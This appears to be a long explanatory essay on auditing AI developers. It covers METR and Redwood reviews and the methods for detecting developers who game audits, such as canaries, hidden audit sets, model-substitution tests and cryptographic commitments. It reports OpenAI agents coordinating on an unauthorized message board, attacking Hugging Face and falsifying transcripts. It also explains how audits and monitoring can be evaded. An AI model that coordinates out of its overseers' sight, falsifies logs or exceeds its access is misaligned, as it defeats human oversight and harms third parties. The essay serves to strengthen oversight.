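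Anthropic used estimates of effective compute (roughly, how much computing power a model's training would have taken without improvements in method) to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR says it could not directly verify these estimates. It also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, to make its claim of not finding any concerning ones more convincing. In any audit, a developer's report that it found no incidents is informative only if someone was looking for them, so the auditor should ask how many people searched, what they searched, and what they would have counted as an incident.

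METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic review the text before publication, and METR says Anthropic changed nothing. But Anthropic had already had a chance to respond to earlier drafts. One draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. Review ought to improve a report in this way, but a deceptive developer would also learn from the drafts which of its arguments the auditor doubted, so it helps that METR published both counts.

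When METR announced the review, it wrote that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Its agreement that the risk was low therefore depends on honest answers. For its review of a later Anthropic sabotage report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. More answers gave METR more chances to notice a contradiction, but they were still Anthropic's own claims.

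### The Frontier Risk Report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could test the models itself, and it drew on an exercise in which one of its staff had attacked Anthropic's monitoring system. This was better evidence than METR had for the 2025 review, which relied largely on materials and answers from Anthropic.

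METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The first part of this conclusion is unwelcome news for the companies, so they had no obvious reason to fabricate evidence for it. The second part is reassuring, and it depends on the companies having provided their best models and described their monitoring accurately. A skeptical reader should therefore be more confident in the first part.

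The companies could not veto METR's public report, but METR needed their approval to include their private information. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. A company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its private information. METR states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

The right to leave silently limits what readers can infer from the whole report. If companies with bad results could withdraw without anyone knowing, the ones that stayed might make the industry look safer than it is. There's no evidence that any company withdrew, but this rule would hide a withdrawal. An auditor that has to offer silent exit could publish the number of companies that started, without naming them. Companies would presumably object because there are so few leading developers that readers might guess who had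 left.

### Redaction statements

The *Frontier Risk Report* has a redaction statement at the top, in which the auditor, METR, tells readers whether the developers removed anything that mattered. METR stated that, apart from the cuts noted in the report, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

METR decided what was important, and it is open about how it decided. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR didn't mention these cuts individually because it didn't consider them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The statement therefore means METR thinks a reader who had seen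 the missing material would reach the same conclusions, even though some of that material was interesting.

A redaction statement covers only what the auditor saw. It would disclose a paragraph the developer cut from the auditor's draft, but it can be accurate and still omit a record the developer never showed the auditor. Readers should therefore also look for the list of refused requests and gaps in access.

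METR's 2025 review offers a better model for describing redactions, partly because the redactions were small. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate. METR then assessed the scope of the redactions, whether Anthropic's public reasons for them held up, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. The only redactions it identified as material concerned the growth in effective compute and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic noted in the final version that METR had seen the compute estimate and included some details about the differences between the models.

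An auditor should ask for all of this in the contract. If the developer won't let the auditor mark every cut individually, a table describing the missing evidence in general terms is a reasonable substitute.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what METR and Redwood Research learned in six days at the company. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI set the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. OpenAI initially planned for two days on site, but invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps described in their drafts.

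The biggest gap was in the sample of transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were representative, the investigators drew random messages from a copy of the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

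OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, leaving one unaccounted for. By the usual statistical calculation, one miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 5 percent of messages coming from agents whose transcripts were missing. Because some transcripts were also incomplete, the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

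OpenAI seems to have been trying to help the investigators, but its first selection missed about 70 percent of the activity, and their drafts changed substantially once they had the fuller set. This is the best demonstration so far of why auditors should check samples that they didn't draw. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, so a log can be false even when the developer is honest.

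The transcripts and the message board both came from OpenAI, so checking one against the other protects less against deception than against mistakes. A company that wanted to hide an episode could have removed it from both, but it would have had to do so consistently across more than a million board entries, some of which other agents had read and discussed. An auditor can make this harder by checking in both directions, looking for board messages in the transcripts and for transcript messages on the board.

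The investigators had much better evidence for the end of the investigation period than for its start. OpenAI said it chose July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Hugging Face separately reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts were consistent with this. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository that day, but confirming this was outside the investigators' scope. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI says it erased the earlier messages by switching to a new copy of the repository. For the days in between, they had only OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

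The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their main tool. They had too much material to read, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol analyze it, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They say their method was not robust to deception by the analysis agents. An auditor in this position should read a random subset by hand and, if the developer allows it, have another company's model analyze some of the same transcripts.

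OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version of the report had more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on matters beyond confidentiality, and Wijk and colleagues edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In their redaction statement, they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

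### Objections to the OpenAI terms

Critics generally praised the investigators but objected to the terms. They thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. The seven questions didn't cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The dates left out relevant events, since agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Critics also complained that the investigators couldn't experiment on the internal model behind about 95 percent of the activity and had to rely on a model that had taken part in it.

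The most serious objection came from a critic who argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and the investigators need that company's goodwill to be invited to the next incident. The critic thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to one. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return when their first access proved inadequate.

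Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about serious incidents, which companies mostly do voluntarily. They knew their conduct might make other developers less willing to bring in outsiders, and they say this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions and credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

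These are good reasons to accept the terms. If the investigators had refused, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account and whatever Hugging Face chose to publish. But these reasons don't justify trusting the result more than its evidence allows, and the critics are right that the work isn't independent oversight.

But the objections apply more strongly to some findings than to others. The report's estimate that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack is bad news for OpenAI, which could have softened the report but let the estimate through. The finding that agents rarely wrote about evading detection by humans is more reassuring, and it came from searches that GPT-5.6 Sol ran on transcripts OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out much clearer examples. OpenAI's researchers told them that the company's own monitoring hadn't found anything notable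 so far, but this adds little because it is another claim from the same company.

### One claim taken through the ranking

Suppose a developer claims that "training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought". Auditors often read the chain of thought to find out what a model is trying to do. If the developer penalized the model whenever it wrote about cheating, the model may have learned to cheat without writing about it. The table shows the evidence an auditor could collect.

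| Evidence, by rank | Who made, held, selected or could have changed it | What it supports by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The auditor slips hints into test questions and checks whether the model's reasoning admits to using them | The auditor wrote the questions; the developer ran the model | How openly this model reasons on these questions, but not how the developer trained it |
| 2. The auditor reruns the code that scored the model in training, then changes only the written reasoning and runs it again | The developer wrote and held the code; the auditor drew the examples at random | Whether this code rewards or penalizes the reasoning, if it's the code the developer used |
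| 3. Another evaluator's notes on an earlier checkpoint | The evaluator made and held the notes; the developer chose the checkpoint | Whether the reasoning changed between versions, but not why |
| 4. Logs showing which scoring rules were active during training | The developer's systems made them and its engineers could edit them; the auditor chose the dates | Whether any rule on those dates penalized reasoning |
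| 5. Engineers' messages and design notes from the time | Employees wrote them; the developer held and selected them | What the engineers intended |
| 6. A signed statement that the pressure was negligible | The developer wrote it for the auditor | What the developer is prepared to say |

The highest-ranked item isn't the most useful here, because a model might reason openly on the auditor's questions even if the developer had penalized it for other kinds of reasoning. Rerunning the scoring code tests the claim more directly. The developer could hand over the wrong code, but the auditor can check whether the logs show the same code running on the dates in question. A dishonest developer would then have to falsify both the code and the logs consistently, and make sure that no engineer's old message contradicted them.

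If pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor should find out why before deciding which to believe. If the logs show a penalty that was denied in the signed statement, the logs are probably right, but an engineer may have forgotten about a short experiment. If the rerun shows no effect but an old message reads "we're still penalizing this", the auditor should give the message more weight than its low rank suggests and ask for earlier versions of the code.

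In the 2025 review, METR mainly had the lowest-ranked item, Anthropic's answer, which was later corrected. After the correction, METR wrote that Opus 4 might have learned not to write down reasoning about misaligned goals, especially if training had put pressure on its reasoning. It rated this a significant issue that slightly reduced its confidence, but still thought the risk was low because the model's abilities were limited and because of experience with earlier models.

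### Wording the conclusion

Consistent verbs are the simplest way to show what an auditor checked. The auditor should write "we found" only for results it produced, "we reproduced" for results it reran, "the logs we received show" for logs it was given, and "the developer stated" for the developer's claims. Wijk and colleagues mostly write this way. They report that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and add that they didn't notice any evidence of redaction. They also relay OpenAI's estimate that the main board captured at least 95 percent of the agents' unauthorized communication through the software repository, and say that their own understanding was consistent with this, though they hadn't investigated it carefully.

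If an auditor relies on forty representations from the developer and lists them all in an appendix, consistent verbs won't show readers which ones matter most. METR criticized Anthropic's 2025 report partly for not making clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. The auditor should apply this test to each thing it took on trust. If the conclusion would change, the assumption belongs in the same sentence as the conclusion. Otherwise it can go in the appendix.

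For the claim about the chain of thought, an overconfident auditor might write: "Our audit confirmed that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning." If the auditor had reruns, logs and a signed statement, it could write this instead:

> Assuming that the developer gave us the scoring code it used, we found no sign that training penalized the model's written reasoning. We ran the code on 400 random training examples, and changing the reasoning never changed the score. The logs for twelve dates we chose show the same code in use. The developer stated that it used no other scoring code. It declined to show us the logs for the first month of training, citing trade secrets, so we draw no conclusion about that month.

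This version is longer and less reassuring, but a reader can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. If the sample was random and the code genuine, the 400 examples also allow the auditor to be 95 percent confident that the reasoning affected the score in fewer than 1 percent of all the examples.

Auditors should also state which version and dates their conclusion applies to, because the developer may revise its claims afterwards. METR reviewed two versions of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in line with its second review, and promised to publish a further review if changes in the new text materially affected its opinion. Without a commitment like this, a developer could rewrite the claim after the audit and still cite the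 auditor's approval.

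## Testing whether the auditor is shown the system that users get

An auditor who tests a model through the developer's API usually has to assume that it is the same system ordinary users get. Regulators made the same assumption about Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were programmed to reduce emissions during tests. Several methods can check this assumption, and each relies on something the developer doesn't control or doesn't know, such as answers the auditor collected from an ordinary account.

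### Why more questions don't help

An auditor that sees answers from only one interface can't detect any manipulation that makes those answers pass. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since retitled and revised).

The proof assumes that the developer knows the auditor's questions and how the auditor will score the answers. If the system's real answers would pass, the developer sends them. If they would fail, the developer looks for others that would pass. If no possible answers would pass, every developer would fail and the audit would be pointless. Otherwise the developer sends the passing answers, and the auditor can't tell them from those of an honest developer whose system really gives those answers. A longer audit has the same problem, because the developer can alter the answers to the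 extra questions in the same way.

The paper demonstrates this with a simulated model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The model gave women a positive answer 24 percent as often as men, far below the 80 percent that a US employment guideline treats as acceptable. Once the simulated developer changed about 32 percent of the women's negative answers to positive, an auditor who used only the audit interface concluded that the model complied.

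The result doesn't apply if the developer can't recognize the auditor's questions, or if the auditor has some answers from elsewhere. Each practical remedy relies on one of these conditions.

### How few answers the developer has to change

Most research on this problem uses the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of positive answers from a yes-or-no system. Suppose a lender's model approves 30 percent of applicants from one group and 24 percent from another. The gap d is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. The auditor sets a tolerance ε, say 0.05, and fails the lender if d is larger than ε.

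Changing one answer changes only one group's approval rate, by one divided by the number of people from that group in the test. A developer therefore gets the most from each change by altering answers in the smaller group. If that group has n_min people, the minimum number of altered answers is

m = (d − ε) × n_min, rounded up.

In an audit of 400 applicants, 200 from each group, the lender's model actually approves 60 people in the first group and 48 in the second, a gap of 6 percentage points. The lender has to hide one point of that gap, which takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 altered answers. If it changes two refusals in the second group to approvals, that group's approval rate rises from 24 to 25 percent, and the lender passes.

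Uneven groups make it easier to hide a gap by altering answers. If the audit has 360 people from one group and only 40 from the other, one altered answer moves the smaller group's rate by 2.5 percentage points, enough to hide a gap of that size. An auditor that can choose its sample should make the groups about equal. But even with equal groups, altering 20 of 400 answers would hide a gap of 10 percentage points, which most people would consider serious discrimination.

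### Canaries

A canary is an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows from another source. If the developer's answer to a canary is different, the auditor has caught an alteration. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of this as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of audit queries, m is the number of answers the developer alters, k is the number of canaries among the queries, and q is the chance that a canary looks like any other query to the developer. A given canary is among the altered answers with probability m/n, and multiplying by q allows for canaries that the developer recognizes and leaves alone. The expression in brackets is then the chance that one canary catches nothing, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all of them do.

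The table shows the chance of detection for an audit of 400 queries when the developer recognizes no canaries (q = 1).

| Canaries | 2 altered answers | 20 altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 22.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.4% |

A few canaries are likely to catch a developer that alters many answers, but unlikely to catch one that alters only a few to pass the threshold. The formula slightly understates the chance of detection because it treats the canaries as independent draws. By exact count, 100 canaries would have a 43.8 percent chance of catching a developer that altered two answers. To raise that to 95 percent, the auditor would have to know 311 of the 400 answers in advance, which would leave little need for the audit.

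The real odds may be worse because the developer may recognize some of the canaries. If it recognizes half of them, 20 canaries detect the alteration of 20 answers only about 40 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that the developer is as likely to alter the answer to a canary as the answer to any other query. But a careful developer would alter answers in borderline cases, and auditors tend to choose canaries with clear-cut answers.

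A canary's known answer should also be the one the system gives to users, which isn't necessarily the correct one. Godinot and colleagues suggest that people could label the canaries by hand or that the auditor could get the answers from the public product. The public product seems better. If the public model's answers differ from the human labels 5 percent of the time, 100 canaries will produce about five mismatches even if nobody has cheated, and the auditor won't notice two altered answers among them.

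### Comparing the audit interface with the public one

The most direct test is for the auditor to collect answers as an ordinary user and compare them with the answers from the audit interface. For the 2024 European elections, researchers compared TikTok's official data interface with its public one and found significant discrepancies. Such a comparison can't by itself distinguish deception from poor engineering.

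Sometimes the two sources should match exactly, for example when an auditor fetches the same social media posts through a data interface and from the website. A single unexplained mismatch is then suspicious. Usually the auditor can't expect an exact match. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, for example, while the public version accepts only a résumé. The auditor could guess gender from the first name, but some guesses will be wrong, and the resulting mismatches will look like altered answers.

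Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the auditor's matching method. The auditor estimates how often the method goes wrong, works out how many mismatches an honest developer would produce, and accuses the developer only if it produces significantly more. Suppose the auditor compares 200 cases with a method that is right 94 percent of the time. An honest developer would produce 12 mismatches on average, and more than 18 would be unusual. A developer that altered 10 percent of its answers would produce about 30. In the simulated income audit, the researchers guessed gender from the last letter of French first names, which was right 94.2 percent of the time. Checking 127 of 750 queries against the public version caught the manipulation 70 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest developer.

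The auditor must estimate for itself how often comparisons fail when the developer has altered nothing. If the developer supplied this error rate, it could claim 15 percent, and 30 mismatches out of 200 would then look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who can set the error rate can always hide its alterations.

The comparison also fails if the developer recognizes the auditor's ordinary account and gives it special treatment. To avoid this, the paper suggests changing internet addresses and imitating normal behavior. An auditor could also recruit real customers to ask some of the questions from their existing accounts. The contract should include the developer's general consent to undisclosed test accounts, so that nobody can later call them a breach of the terms of service.

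### Private knowledge about the right answers

An auditor that can't get the system's answers from a second source may still know roughly what good answers would look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor with its own labeled examples. The auditor checks whether the developer's answers are fair and whether they agree with the labels about as often as a competent model's would. A developer that alters many answers to look fair may fail the second check.

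The labels have to stay private, because a developer that knows them can always find answers that are both fair and plausible, at least under the paper's assumptions. A public benchmark of any size therefore can't serve as this kind of check.

Private labels offer limited protection because the auditor has to tolerate honest mistakes. Suppose good models get 15 percent of cases wrong, so the auditor accepts any error rate up to 15 percent. A developer whose real model gets only 10 percent wrong can then alter 5 percent of its answers without exceeding the limit, even if every alteration turns a right answer into a wrong one. In an audit of 400 queries that is 20 answers, enough to hide a gap of 0.10 between two groups of equal size, and a more accurate model would let the developer alter more.

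The auditor's labels are also no use if they show no gap between the groups. In that case, the smallest change that makes the developer's answers fair also brings them closer to the labels, so the auditor has no chance of noticing the change.

In experiments with census records and celebrity photographs, developers could hide unfairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to detect smiles, the hidden gap shrank toward zero as the auditor used more examples, up to 5,000. Good models rarely disagree about whether someone is smiling, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other three settings, the developer could still hide some unfairness however many examples the auditor had. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore choose private questions that competent systems rarely get wrong.

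### Hiding the audit inside a larger set

To alter two of the 400 answers that an auditor will score, a developer has to know which 400 they are. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 hides this from the developer. Under this protocol, an audit of 400 queries might go as follows.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a much larger set of candidate questions, say 2,000.
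2. The developer runs its system on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that lets the auditor detect any later change to the table.
3. The auditor secretly chooses 400 questions, including its canaries, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The developer's computer multiplies the whole table by this list without decrypting it. Entries multiplied by 0 drop out, so the auditor decrypts the result and gets only the answer it wanted. The computer processes every entry the same way, so the developer learns nothing about the auditor's choice.

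The developer now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, and with a margin, because the auditor's random 400 may by chance look worse than the full 2,000. The main theorem gives a number of altered answers that is enough for the developer to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min, rounded up.

Here d is the gap across the candidate set, and N_min and n_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and in the auditor's sample. The square root is the safety margin. With 200 people per group in the sample and δ = 5 percent, it is about 0.21. A lender can't get its gap 0.21 below a tolerance of 0.05, because a gap can't be smaller than zero, so the best it can do is remove the gap completely. If the true gap is 0.06 and the candidate set has 1,000 people from each group, the lender has to alter 60 answers, or 3 percent of the total.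 Using 20 canaries would catch this about 46 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the same lender in the ordinary audit.

But the theorem shows only how many alterations are enough, not how many are necessary. A bolder lender could alter 10 of the 2,000 answers. That would bring the gap across the candidate set down to the tolerance, and the lender would pass about half the time. Ten out of 2,000 is the same proportion as two out of 400, so the canaries would work no better than before. The protocol helps mainly against a developer that wants to be nearly certain of passing.

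Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven settings drawn from data on credit defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech, with a developer that wanted to hide half of its gap. The chance of detection roughly doubled, because the safety margin was larger than the tolerance in every setting, so the calculation had the developer removing the whole gap instead of half of it. For race in the reoffending data, the chance rose from 37 to 60 percent with 20 canaries and from 68 to 90 percent with 50. In the hate speech data, where the smaller group was only 8 percent of the set and the gap was tiny, it rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent even with 50 canaries. These figures come from the canary formula, not from attempts to cheat a working audit.

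The cryptography takes little compute. With a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, each lookup took about a millisecond. With an 8-gigabyte table, each lookup took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes of traffic. These figures exclude the initial setup. The developer's main computation is running its system on every candidate question, which is trivial for a few thousand questions.

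The protocol's main weakness is that the developer still sees all 2,000 candidate questions. It could answer all of them with a more cautious system than the one users get, much as Meta could clean up the popular Ad Library searches because it knew what they were. Hiding the auditor's choice doesn't prevent this, so the auditor still needs canaries or a comparison with the public product. Running the model on encrypted questions would solve the problem, but it is still too slow and restrictive for most purposes.

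### Switching models after the audit

A developer could also answer every audit question honestly, then replace the model the following week. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analyze this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assume that the new model must give the same answers to the audit questions as the old one, because the auditor could ask them again. An auditor might hope to choose questions whose answers determine the rest of the model's behavior.

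For very flexible models this is impossible. If a model can learn any pattern of answers, the auditor can't infer anything about one answer from another, and no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. The range of gaps still open to the developer starts at 2, the distance between total bias toward one group and total bias toward the other, and shrinks by the fraction of each group that the auditor tests. Testing 10 percent of both groups therefore leaves a range of 1.8. In experiments, more flexible types of model also left the developer more room.

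An auditor gains little from elaborate question selection here and would do better to save some of its budget for new questions after the release.

### Testing which language model is answering

In the language model version of this problem, called model substitution, a service advertises one model and runs another. Research on it began with the risk to customers of hosting companies and resellers, which can save money by running a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes possible tricks that include running a compressed copy of the model, substituting another model on randomly chosen requests, and evading benchmark tests.

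The usual approach is to ask the suspect service and a trusted copy of the model the same questions many times, then test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, character by character or word by word. It flags the service if the two sets of answers differ more than answers within each set differ from one another. With 25 prompts, about 10 answers to each, and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against copies that were compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It was much weaker against a copy at half the usual numerical precision.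 It detected completely different models almost every time, but related models within Meta's Llama family only about 75 percent of the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that hosted four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate they used, chance alone would produce less than one mismatch on average. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a company may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses his role and says he did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

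*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a service is running the model it claims to run. Language models asked to pick a random number, letter or color from a list have favorites, which vary from model to model. The researchers ask five such questions a total of 250 times and compare the frequencies of the answers with those from a trusted service. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. But a changed system prompt or setting can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same, and a dishonest service that recognizes the questions can send only those to the genuine model.

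A service might also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that requires the claimed model's weights. The auditor measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to write each answer, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, such as the temperature (how much randomness the service allows), and counts the answers that still look very unlikely. An honest service should produce few of them, whatever its settings.

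| Test | What the auditor needs | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sample answers from a trusted copy | 5% | Median 77.4% for a compressed or watermarked model, with about 250 answers |
| Miao and colleagues | Access to a trusted service | 5% (nominal) | High for a complete swap, with 250 requests |
| *API-TAIL* | The weights | At most 6.9% on any of 26 services presumed honest | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when the service swaps 10% of 200 requests |

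*API-TAIL* also adapted the test of Gao and colleagues and another older one to allow for the same range of honest settings. As the company adapted them, neither could detect a 10 percent swap at all. An auditor should therefore ask which honest differences a test allows for before relying on its error rates. The *API-TAIL* test also misses some swaps. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test caught it only 7 percent of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

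This weakness matters for audits of developers. A reseller that wants to save money may use an entirely different model, but a developer that wants to impress an auditor would more likely use a close relative of its own model, perhaps with extra training in refusing requests. Somewhat encouragingly, when Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model further on computer code, their test detected the change more than half the time on unrelated text from Wikipedia.

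A more basic difficulty is that these tests need a trusted reference. The auditor can run its own copy of a model with public weights, but for a private model, everything the auditor could compare with comes from the developer. The test can then show that the audit interface and the public product behave alike, which is valuable, but it can't show that either runs the checkpoint the developer named.

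An auditor can also compare a service's current output with an earlier sample to test whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and includes further training, compression and a new system prompt among the changes an auditor might look for. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged model two or three times a year, so the auditor should rerun the test on new questions before accusing anyone.

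### What carries over to generated text

The tests of model identity were designed for generated text. The proofs about altered answers and hidden audit sets are about systems that answer yes or no, but many claims about language models take that form once each answer is scored as, for example, a refusal or harmful help.

The detectability result carries over, because its argument doesn't depend on the answers being yes or no. It assumes only that the developer recognizes the questions, knows the scoring and can produce passing answers. When the claim is about refusals, a short apology is enough to pass. A developer that wants to make a dangerous model look incapable can return failed attempts just as easily.

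The same arithmetic applies to any score that is a percentage. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 99 percent of harmful requests, and an auditor sends 400. The real model would comply with 12, but the claim allows only 4, so the developer has to replace 8 answers. With 20 canaries chosen at random from the 400, the auditor would notice about 33 percent of the time.

The auditor is much more likely to detect altered answers if it chooses canaries that it knows get harmful answers from the public product, because all of the altered answers must be among the 12 harmful ones. If three of the 12 are canaries and the developer replaces 8 without recognizing them, the auditor has about a 98 percent chance of catching the substitution. Finding three reliable ways to make the public model misbehave is probably a better use of an auditor's time than preparing a hundred ordinary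 canaries.

However, language models often give different answers to the same question even when the system has not changed, so one mismatch proves little. The auditor should send each canary many times through both routes and compare how often it gets harmful help. If a request gets harmful help in 18 of 20 attempts from ordinary accounts and in none of 20 through the audit interface, chance is not a believable explanation.

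Private knowledge works best for questions with definite answers and poorly for matters of judgment. The hidden audit set should work for written answers to a fixed list of questions. Godinot and colleagues expect their guarantees to extend to other measures as long as one altered answer can change the result only by a known amount. But in a conversation or a long software task, the auditor's next message depends on the last reply, so the developer can't prepare a table of answers in advance.

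The theorem about random questions concerns estimating a gap between two groups when the developer may switch models later. It doesn't show that random prompts are as good as skilled attackers at making a model misbehave, so an auditor looking for dangerous behavior should still follow up promising leads.

Before a release, the auditor has no public product to compare with, but it can save its questions and the answers, then repeat a random selection from ordinary accounts once the model is public. The developer may have changed the model in the meantime for good reasons, so the contract should require it to declare every change before the auditor repeats the test. This won't work for a version that the public never gets, such as the "railfree" checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave METR. In that case, the auditor has to trust the developer about which weights produced the answers, unless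 the processor that ran the model can attest to it.

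## Proofs and secure hardware that replace the developer's word

Outside tests can show that two interfaces behave alike, but not which checkpoint is behind them. To establish that, the auditor needs evidence that the developer couldn't have faked even on its own computers. Five methods can supply some of this evidence, though each still requires the auditor to trust something.

| Method | What the developer does | What the auditor checks | What this proves | What the auditor still trusts |
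|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Publishes a short code calculated from its weights or logs | Whether the files it sees later give the same code | Nobody has changed the files since | That they were the right files, and true, at the start |
| Proof of inference | Runs the committed model on a question and calculates a proof | The proof, against the commitment, the question and the answer | The committed model gives this answer | That the committed model is the one in use, and that the checking software works |
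| Attested hardware | Runs the model and the test in a protected part of a processor | The processor's signature and the codes in its report | This test ran on this model and gave this result | The processor's maker, and that nobody has broken the protection |
| Proof of training | Commits to its data, training code and intermediate checkpoints | Some of the training steps, by repeating them or checking a proof | Those steps lead from one checkpoint to the next | The steps it didn't check, and the description of the data |
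| Compute accounting | Declares its chips and what they did | The declared work, against capacity, power use and outside records | No large amount of computing is missing | That the list of chips is complete |

### Commitments and tamper-evident logs

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of a model's weights commits to those weights. It can't later pass off different weights as the same model, and outsiders can't work out the weights from the hash.

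An auditor usually wants to check a few entries in a log without receiving all of it. Suppose a log has a million entries. The developer hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until, after 20 rounds, there is a single hash for the whole log. If the auditor asks for entry 618,204, the developer provides it with the 20 other hashes needed to recalculate the final hash, which take up less than a kilobyte, and keeps the remaining entries private.

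If the developer sends the auditor the log's top hash every evening, the auditor can detect later edits to old entries, because the edited log will no longer match the hash. Computing such commitments takes very little time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a March 2026 paper, reports committing to every intermediate value of a model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds.

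A committed log may have been false or incomplete from the start. An auditor can test for missing entries by sending requests from ordinary accounts and later asking to see them in the log. If the developer leaves out 5 percent of requests at random, 60 test requests have about a 95 percent chance of exposing the omissions. But a dishonest developer would leave out the embarrassing entries, so the auditor should include some requests that the developer's misuse monitoring ought to flag.

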